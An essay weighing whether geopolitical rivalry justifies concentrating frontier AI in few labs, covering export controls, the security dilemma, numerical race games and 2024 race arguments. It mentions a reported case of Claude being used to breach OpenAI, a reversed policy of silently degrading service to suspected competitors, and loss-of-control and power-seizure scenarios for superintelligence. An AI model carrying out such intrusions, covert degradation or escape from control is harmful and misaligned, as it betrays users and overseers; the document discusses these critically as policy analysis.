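# Does rivalry justify concentrating frontier AI capability in few hands?

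## What is being concentrated, and why rivalry is given as the reason

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, commentators and the companies themselves disagree about whether there should be even fewer. The argument for fewer usually starts with the concern that a hostile foreign state could build very powerful AI. On this view, one's own side should build it first, and has a better chance of doing so if it gathers its chips, researchers and secrets in one or a few protected places.

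A government that shares this fear must still decide how to organise its own laboratories. It could merge them into one state-backed project with pooled computing and military-grade security. It could keep them separate and favour two or three through contracts, investment or exemptions from rules. Or it could let many developers compete, hoping that competition at home keeps the country ahead abroad. Each choice gives different people control of the technology, and citizens have reason to care who those people are, whichever country wins the race.

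### Frontier capability at three levels

Frontier AI capability means control over the most capable current AI systems, and over the chips, staff and methods needed to build their successors. The definition includes the means of building successors because models age quickly. A thief who copies a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) has a system that newer ones will soon overtake, and building those newer ones takes chips and researchers. Methods can leak too. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 security researchers used Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, to break into Anthropic's competitor OpenAI and reached many of OpenAI's algorithmic secrets.

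Concentration means that few actors hold frontier AI capability. The actors can be states, organisations within a state, or people within an organisation, and how concentrated the capability is depends on which of these one counts.

The United States and China dominate frontier AI. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation among US organisations. Several firms compete for China's smaller share of capability, and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls that competition brutal.

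Within an organisation, concentration depends on how many people can decide what a model learns to do, who may use it and whether outsiders ever see it. Outsiders find this hard to observe. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers a leading company that trains its AI to follow the chief executive's orders, or keeps its best model for internal use only. She proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use themselves, and should train models to obey the law, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to retrain them in secret. Both proposals would limit what a few people inside a company can do alone, without changing the number of companies.

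Concentration can change at one level without changing at another. In Segal's figures, the American share of the world total is 75 percent and the Chinese share is 15 percent. If, for illustration, three American laboratories split the American share equally, merging them would raise the largest single holder's share from 25 to 75 percent of the world total. Power within the United States would become far more concentrated, but the balance between the two states would change only if the merged project turned out faster or slower than the three laboratories, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Export controls can do the reverse, widening the gap between states without reducing the number of American companies. A merged project might also answer to a single director or to a board, a legislature and the courts, so having only one organisation does not determine how many people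 run it.

The rivalry argument is about the balance of power between states. Showing that a country must lead doesn't show that a single laboratory must lead, so the second claim needs its own justification.

### The forms concentration takes

The most complete form of concentration is a centralised project, in which only one organisation in a country or alliance trains frontier systems. The United States has no such project. The closest thing to one is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, which pools computing for scientists but does not merge laboratories. President Trump launched it in November 2025 and extended it to more than 15 federal agencies the following July. 72news.ru's *Белый дом объявил о более чем 1 млрд долларов для миссии Genesis* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the chipmaker AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and others pledged more than $1 billion to it in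 October 2026. The White House also announced a computing network for over 14 research institutions in ten south-eastern states.

The White House has nonetheless linked Genesis to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The historian Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, finds the comparison unhelpful because the main actors then were scientists, soldiers and officials, while today's are businessmen with large conflicts of interest. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* also argues that the American government started and oversaw the bomb project, whereas private firms started, funded and carried out the quest for AI. A government that wanted a centralised project now would have to take over something it did not build. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the term he has ordered officials to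 substitute for "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it is to coordinate federal agencies and report to the president on AI risks within 120 days, which does not amount to such a takeover.

Restricted access, in which a company sells a strong system only to customers it has vetted, is a milder form of concentration and already common. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, according to TecAdmin's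 *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Export controls concentrate capability in some states by denying chips to a rival. American law already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent such chips in a third country's data centre and use them over the internet. A November 2026 rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), aims to close that route. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence too, with an exemption for qualifying buyers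 whose ultimate parent company is American. The rule therefore also makes it easier for American firms than for others to build data centres in those five countries.

The same rule loosens a different control by formally rescinding a Biden administration regulation on exports of model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The government had already said it would not enforce that regulation. American policy in late 2026 therefore restricts chips far more than finished models.

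State favour, finally, means that a government backs some companies and not others. In June 2026 Trump said that the federal government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Anthropic was staying out of a related proposal under which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. A government that owns part of a few firms gains when those firms beat their competitors. A government can also use its power against a company. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

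### Who holds the frontier in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lead frontier AI, with Chinese firms behind them. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same period. All of these models are closed, so customers use them through the maker's servers and cannot download them. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place. The leader changes often, and Cotra judged in June that the three companies had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years.

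### Rivalry, misuse and the market

The rivalry argument for concentrating frontier AI capability is that a hostile state may develop it first. Trump summarized it in September 2026 as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hashim and colleagues report that he was answering the heads of the major AI companies, who had asked for a slower pace and federal legislation. One of them was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes him arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese Communist Party, and so should make that lead as large as possible. Trump used rivalry to resist regulation, while Amodei uses it to defend measures that hold China back. Neither was arguing for a merger of laboratories, which would require further premises to justify.

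Companies also argue that they must build the technology first because someone worse will build it if they don't, but the rival they cite is a careless competitor rather than a hostile state. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have laboratories focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

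Some critics think the foreign threat is a pretext. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, contends that executives and officials invoke China to sell an unpopular programme, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. That is evidence of a motive to exaggerate the threat, but not that the threat is unreal. Qian's objection is narrower and harder to dismiss. Various evaluations over the past year have put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks they often mistook Chinese ambitions for achievements. So even a real rivalry can be a poor guide to how much concentration it warrants.

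The misuse justification, by contrast, is that criminals or terrorists might use a frontier model to break into computers or make a biological weapon. Most of them cannot train such a model themselves, so refusing them access removes much of the risk. A refusal hinders a rival state with its own chips and laboratories less, because it can build a substitute. This is why restrictions on a model's cyber functions, like those on GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2, are usually justified as preventing misuse. Separate companies can each apply these restrictions by vetting customers and guarding weights, so the restrictions give no obvious reason to have one laboratory instead of three.

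In practice officials treat threats from foreign governments and criminals together. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a single task force in November 2026 to protect American AI from "foreign state and state-sponsored actors", transnational criminal organisations and fraudsters. The threats do overlap when it comes to theft, since the same security measures keep out both spies and thieves. But a measure that works against a gang may do little against a government, and vice versa, so it matters which of them a proposal would stop.

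Restrictions on access can also keep out competitors. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could silently degrade its products for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems with them. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism from researchers. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable. He objects that a company which controls access starts to act as the technology's governor without anyone having given it that role.

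Much of today's concentration arose from costs and incentives, without anyone having to justify it. Konwinski writes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities that produced many of the founding breakthroughs can barely get access to systems built on them. He attributes the drift to the incentives of a few organisations and individuals, and says it is "not by design". Public funding is currently too small to offset it. By Segal's figures, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. New firms keep appearing. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent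 had released a commercial product, and the money, spread over 29 laboratories, is small compared with the cost of frontier training.

Regulation may add to the concentration. On 30 November 2026 Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), citing Axios, reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small developers cannot. The point about fixed costs holds whatever Amodei's motives, though a law could exempt small developers.

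A government that decides to "leave many" may therefore end up with only three. The market already produces a good deal of concentration, so anyone who argues from rivalry has to justify whatever concentration a state adds or declines to undo.

Some people want the state to take over the laboratories for reasons that have nothing to do with China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that the technology is too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such calls, and argues that every major technological revolution has brought similar demands for central management in the name of safety or security. They disagree about whether the people to fear at home are the companies' owners or government officials. A merged project could give people reason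 to fear both, if officials gained the owners' power while the owners stayed in charge of the work.

Rivalry draws attention to what a hostile state might do with frontier AI. But concentrating the technology also changes what a country's own government and companies could do with it, including seizing power. The question is whether protection from outsiders justifies the added risk from the country's own rulers or companies.

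## The security dilemma and what it does and does not recommend

A state that builds up its power for protection can frighten a rival that had no plans to attack. The rival arms in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. He reasoned that groups with no higher authority to protect them seek power to avoid being attacked or dominated, which gives other groups a reason to seek more. A year later the British historian Herbert Butterfield described the psychology behind it. A government knows that it means no harm, but it tends to forget that its rival can't be sure of this. It therefore expects to be trusted and mistakes the rival's fear for hostility.

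Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asks when this fear is strong and when it is weak. Within a country, people can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Between states, he argues, many protective measures also endanger someone else. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

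### Fear, aggression and arms races

In its pure form, the dilemma involves two states that are both content with the status quo. It does not describe a determined aggressor such as Nazi Germany, which in 1939 was arming to conquer its neighbours. Polish reassurances would not have stopped it. Concessions that calm a frightened state can encourage an aggressive one, so a government needs to know which it faces. This can be hard to tell from outside because both arm. Jervis adds that a contented state may not stay contented, since leaders and values change and no government can bind its successors. A government can therefore have reason to arm against a rival that is peaceful today. Determining whether fear, ambition or neither drives China's AI programme requires evidence about China as well as theory.

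In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Mutual fear can cause one, but so can plans for conquest or pressure from arms manufacturers. States can also fear each other without racing, for instance when both can defend themselves cheaply. So heavy spending on AI in two countries doesn't prove that they are caught in a security dilemma, especially when much of the spending comes from companies seeking profit.

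In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Jervis contrasts it with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers to stay as long as the others stay. A hunter who doubts the others may still leave, and if he voices his doubts, they have more reason to leave too. Jervis called the international version of this the "spiral model". Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that states that want only security can increase competition and worsen their relations.

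A security dilemma can take the form of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and which one it is matters for policy. In a stag hunt, players who trust each other enough will cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by cheating even a partner it trusts completely. Repeated play helps because a player that cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

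### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. When defence is easier, two rivals can both be safe, but when attack is easier, waiting is dangerous and striking first is tempting. The second is distinguishability, meaning whether others can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. A fortress can't move, for example, so it alarms neighbours less than a tank division does. Together the two conditions produce four possible worlds.

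| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can tell defence from offence** | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; offensive arms give warning of it |
| **Others cannot tell** | A dilemma, but both sides can still be secure at once | Doubly dangerous: protection looks like preparation for attack, and striking first pays |

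Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Anthropic sells Claude to ordinary businesses, and the same model has supported American military operations in Iran. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look nearly identical, and both sectors use it so widely that an inspector could hardly check one without learning secrets about the other. A drone network that monitors crops, for example, could carry out battlefield reconnaissance after small changes. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to tell apart from civilian technology, since a crewless warship doesn't need the living quarters that would set it apart from a crewless cargo vessel.

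Rivals also struggle to measure each other's AI capability. Governments can use satellites to count missiles and planes, but AI is harder to count, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Tests of what a model can do are also imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same laboratories and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. In a crisis, both might expect to win a war, which would make war more likely.

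Experts disagree on whether AI favours attack. AI might help someone design a biological weapon, or locate the submarines and mobile launchers that let a nuclear power retaliate after a first strike. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any state could rely on AI to disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off networks. This seems a strong reply to the claim that AI will make nuclear deterrence obsolete, but a weaker one to the fear that it will. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that governments act on what they believe about a technology, so a leader who wrongly expects a disarming strike may still attack to prevent one.

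Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the balance can also shift, towards attack while spending is low and towards defence once it is high. As a simplified example from computer security, suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that attacker and defender search separately and are equally good at finding them, and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, about 9 are usable. If each finds 50 percent, the number rises to 25, and if each finds 90 percent, it falls back to 9.

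A tool that finds flaws can make everyone less safe at first and safer later, if defenders get it as early as attackers and act on what they find. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers makes sense on this reasoning, because those customers can repair flaws before others exploit them. The pattern need not hold in other fields, such as biology. A company can send out a software repair in hours, but a new vaccine takes far longer to reach a population, so more spending by both attackers and defenders may not help the defenders in time.

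AI is therefore in the lower half of the table, where others can't tell defence from offence. It is unsettled whether offence or defence has the advantage, and the answer may differ between computer networks, disease and nuclear weapons. This uncertainty is a reason for fear, since a cautious government may plan as if offence has the advantage.

### A game with numbers

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that Nicholson never considered what would happen if neither did. People who argue that a country must develop powerful AI because its rival may do so make the same omission unless they also consider mutual restraint.

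Suppose that two states each choose between restraint and racing. Each payoff below shows how good an outcome is for the state receiving it. The payoffs are illustrative rather than measured.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own state restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Own state races** | 3 | 2 |

A state does best by matching its rival. If the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. The better choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 2/3. A state that is only 60 percent confident that its rival will show restraint should race, even though both states prefer mutual restraint.

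Now suppose restraining alone is worth −2 instead of 0, because the winner could dictate terms. The threshold rises to 0.8, so the state needs to be surer of its rival's intentions even though they haven't changed. If instead restraining alone stays at 0 and racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round even certainty that the rival will restrain wouldn't justify restraint.

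People who argue about racing often disagree, without saying so, about one of these numbers: the harm a state suffers if it holds back and its rival does not. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, so they judged this harm to be fairly small. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Jervis considers this harm the strongest driver of the security dilemma, because a state that can't survive a mistake must act on suspicion instead of waiting to see what its rival does.

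### Two models of a race to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) defeats itself. ASI is AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept race supporters' assumptions that the first state to build ASI would gain a military advantage decisive enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then ask what such governments should expect from a race.

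One danger is war, since a rational rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Another is loss of control. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it. A lead that large probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to develop controls. Even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither build artificial superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the structure of the stag hunt.

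In their example, mutual restraint pays 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. By the same calculation as before, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough. But the threshold is so low partly because they put restraint alone only one point below mutual racing. If ASI gives its owner total dominance, the gap could be much larger. With restraint alone at −50 and the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold would be about 86 percent. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race that ends in nuclear war or an uncontrollable machine is also a disaster, so the payoff for mutual racing should fall too. The threshold would then stay low, but only for a government that considers a mutual race almost as bad as defeat.

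Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which a state would race. Suppose that American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance no better than losing control, and care only about survival, they will build. By the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the chance of China building ASI to 5 percent would make it safer not to build.

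The argument fails for a government that is confident it can win without a war and control what it builds. Such a government would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't rule out that a well-informed government would think this way. Their argument is also weaker if AI improves gradually and rivals can keep pace, because no one then gains a decisive advantage. But the urgent reason for racing also disappears in that case.

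*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how bad loss of control has to be before self-interested states would pause. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely to the rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all). An uncontrolled ASI is a loss of *C* for both states, and *C* can be greater than 1. Racing improves a state's odds of winning against a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. There is no such risk if a paused state wins.

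The results depend mainly on *C*. Take two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize, and the authors' lower setting for technological uncertainty. Their formulas then give the following ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

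A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. With *W* at 0.7, the pause becomes stable once *C* reaches about 0.8, so states could agree to pause even if they thought loss of control somewhat less bad than a safe win is good. When one state is ahead, it may pause out of fear of catastrophe while the state behind races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

These figures depend on the assumptions behind them. The 15 percent risk is a judgement rather than a measurement of how much danger a race adds. It is based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, the same formula would make a mutual pause stable only once *C* reached about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat the contest as a single decision between two unified states,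 whereas real governments could change course several times and answer to voters and lobbies.

A more serious limitation is that when both states "pause" in the formulas, one of them still wins, only safely. The uncertainty setting changes how reliably the stronger state wins, but it never allows for ASI being impossible. The formulas therefore compare reckless development with careful development, and are of little help in judging whether states would accept a lasting ban.

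Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risk. But the declaration does not commit any country to a pause. The leaders who would have to order one may put *C* much lower than the public does, as President Trump's resistance to a slower pace in September 2026 suggests. The calculation is most useful for identifying the source of a disagreement, since a hawk and an advocate of a pause may differ only in the values they assign to *C* or *W*.

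Both models treat each country as one player, so neither has anything to say about how many laboratories a country should have.

### Reassurance and verification

The security dilemma explains why two states that want only safety can frighten each other, but it doesn't follow that either should race. In the first numerical game, a state races because it doubts that its rival will hold back. It can respond to that doubt by arming, or by finding ways to make each side more confident that the other will hold back. Arming protects it if the rival is aggressive, but confirms the fears of a rival that wants only safety.

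Sarah Kreps, in a collection written with Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that faster AI development could reduce danger. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how capable the other's AI is, and that faster, more transparent development could shorten it. Brundage replies that fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as much as speed, and a race gives both sides reasons for secrecy. Her argument therefore supports openness about capabilities more clearly than it supports racing, and it supports a closed national project least of all.

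Some protective measures do little to alarm rivals. Mueller observes that making AI facilities more resilient, or getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack, adds little offensive power. Good information security is similar, since preventing a rival from stealing a model doesn't make that rival more vulnerable to attack. Companies can take these steps without merging. It is harder to reassure a rival through openness. Sharing technology or admitting inspectors may calm the rival, but it may also help the rival attack, and Mueller warns that a country with a threatening reputation won't lose it quickly.

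Verification, in which each side checks whether the other is keeping an agreement, can strengthen the case for restraint even when it is imperfect. In the earlier example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, if each side has an even chance of catching a secret race early enough to join it, and both then get 2, racing alone yields 2.5 on average and restraint alone yields 1. To choose restraint, a side then needs to be only 40% confident that its rival will do the same, down from two-thirds. In the version where racing alone yielded 5, it now averages 3.5, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Racing is therefore no longer always the better choice, and restraint is better when confidence in the rival exceeds two-thirds.

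Katzke and Futerman think states could achieve this for ASI, though not for AI in general. A project to build ASI would need enormous data centres, which satellites and other national sensors can see without anyone revealing secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add checks. They also expect such a project to stand out from civilian AI. That expectation looks doubtful in late 2026, when companies train the most capable systems and sell them to the public. An agreement would have to cover those companies' main products, and a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

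Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about inspecting AI, because inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and military plans. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel with rules that make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. This would improve distinguishability, the condition that AI meets least well. But they say the cartel can work only if a state can't gain a large advantage by cheating or keep a secret lead for long. Supporters of a race usually believe the opposite, so the proposal won't persuade them unless they come to see a lead as less decisive.

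The strongest case against relying on verification is that checks could come too late or stop working. Better algorithms might let a state build ASI on less hardware or spread training over many smaller sites, and Katzke and Futerman concede that either would make a secret project harder to find. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers could build ASI on widely available hardware. If a few months' lead gave a state lasting dominance, discovering its project near the end would help little. In the numerical game, with the payoff for restraint alone at −20, an even chance of catching a secret race in time still leaves a threshold of 0.88, and few governments are that confident in a rival.

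A government that can't check a rival's intentions has some reason to keep its own AI capability strong as insurance. The rival has the same reason, because it can't check the government's intentions either. If the government merged its laboratories behind military secrecy, the rival would no longer see the product launches and public research that now give it some idea of what the laboratories are doing.

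## The argument from rivalry to concentration, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from rivalry to concentration has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower or coerce every rival.
2. A rival will gain that advantage unless our side gains it first.
3. The rival's holding it would be much worse than our holding it.
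4. Concentrating frontier AI capability makes our side likelier to be first, or safer on the way.
5. The dangers of concentration at home are smaller than the danger from the rival, or our institutions can contain them.

Therefore, our side should concentrate frontier AI capability.

The first three premises are about which country leads. Someone who accepts them has a reason to race, at least if the two countries can't agree to hold back. But the premises would be just as true if thirty companies were racing instead of one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out what supporters of a race have to assume. They must assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, is feasible soon, and that controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive strategic advantage.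 They must also assume that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or likely to start. Apart from the point about timing, these assumptions restate the first three premises, and none of them concerns how many organisations should do the work.

Premise 4 makes that connection by claiming that one project or a favoured few would be faster or safer than many competitors. Premise 5 is necessary because a faster project could still harm freedom at home more than it improves security abroad. Premise 5 is also in tension with premise 1, since AI that could overpower a nuclear-armed rival could also be used against the country that built it. So the more confident someone is that AI will be decisive, the harder it is to argue that its dangers at home are small.

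### Three versions from 2024

Three prominent versions of the argument appeared in 2024. Only *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published that June by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for a centralised project. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, that China could compete for it, and that a dictatorship armed with it might never fall. In *IV. The Project*, he expects the leading American laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress and a few hundred core researchers in a secure location. The government wouldn't have to own the project, which he imagines as a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the state, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

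Aschenbrenner's case for merging relies heavily on the risk of theft. If Chinese intelligence made stealing model weights its top priority, he thinks, a private company probably couldn't stop it. The government would have to vet and monitor the researchers and guard the data centres. He also thinks private laboratories are a greater danger at home than the government is, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The Constitution, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for much longer than any company's board has restrained its chief executive.

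He presents all this as a prediction rather than a recommendation, although he also calls the project the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that such predictions, by describing AI as a struggle for national survival, make that struggle more likely. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether military importance leads to government control. If AGI were a single machine that served as both oracle and army, governments would fight to lock everyone else out. But if it is an ingredient in thousands of products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the industry that supplies it.

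No merger had happened by late 2026, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet passed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made a proposal that was less centralised than its language suggested. The first recommendation in its 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (reprinted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*). According to MeriTalk, the report called for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked the Pentagon to give AI programmes a "DX rating", which would put them first in line for funding and resources. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024)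 adds that the commission stressed partnerships with business and offered no specific investment strategy. Several companies could hold such contracts and still compete, so the proposal resembles the Manhattan Project more in urgency and funding than in organisation.

The commission judged the United States and China "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports. A year later it listed ten priorities for Congress. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* mentions a national quantum computing goal among them but no AGI programme, although one recommendation, on advanced technologies including AI, is classified.

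Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to concentrate capability in a group of countries. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises it, a group of allies would scale up AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI. The strategy requires the allies to lead in AI, but it does not require laboratories to merge.

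Amodei used to worry more about racing. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Triolo thinks the danger is greater now. Amodei's two positions are consistent only if the allies can get far enough ahead to avoid a close race.

### Would AI be decisive?

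Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to open a similar gap within a few years, because billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

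That expectation depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up again. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in AI engineering's current reliance on AI coding agents. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. The survey shows that many specialists take the idea seriously, but they were estimating something no one has observed.

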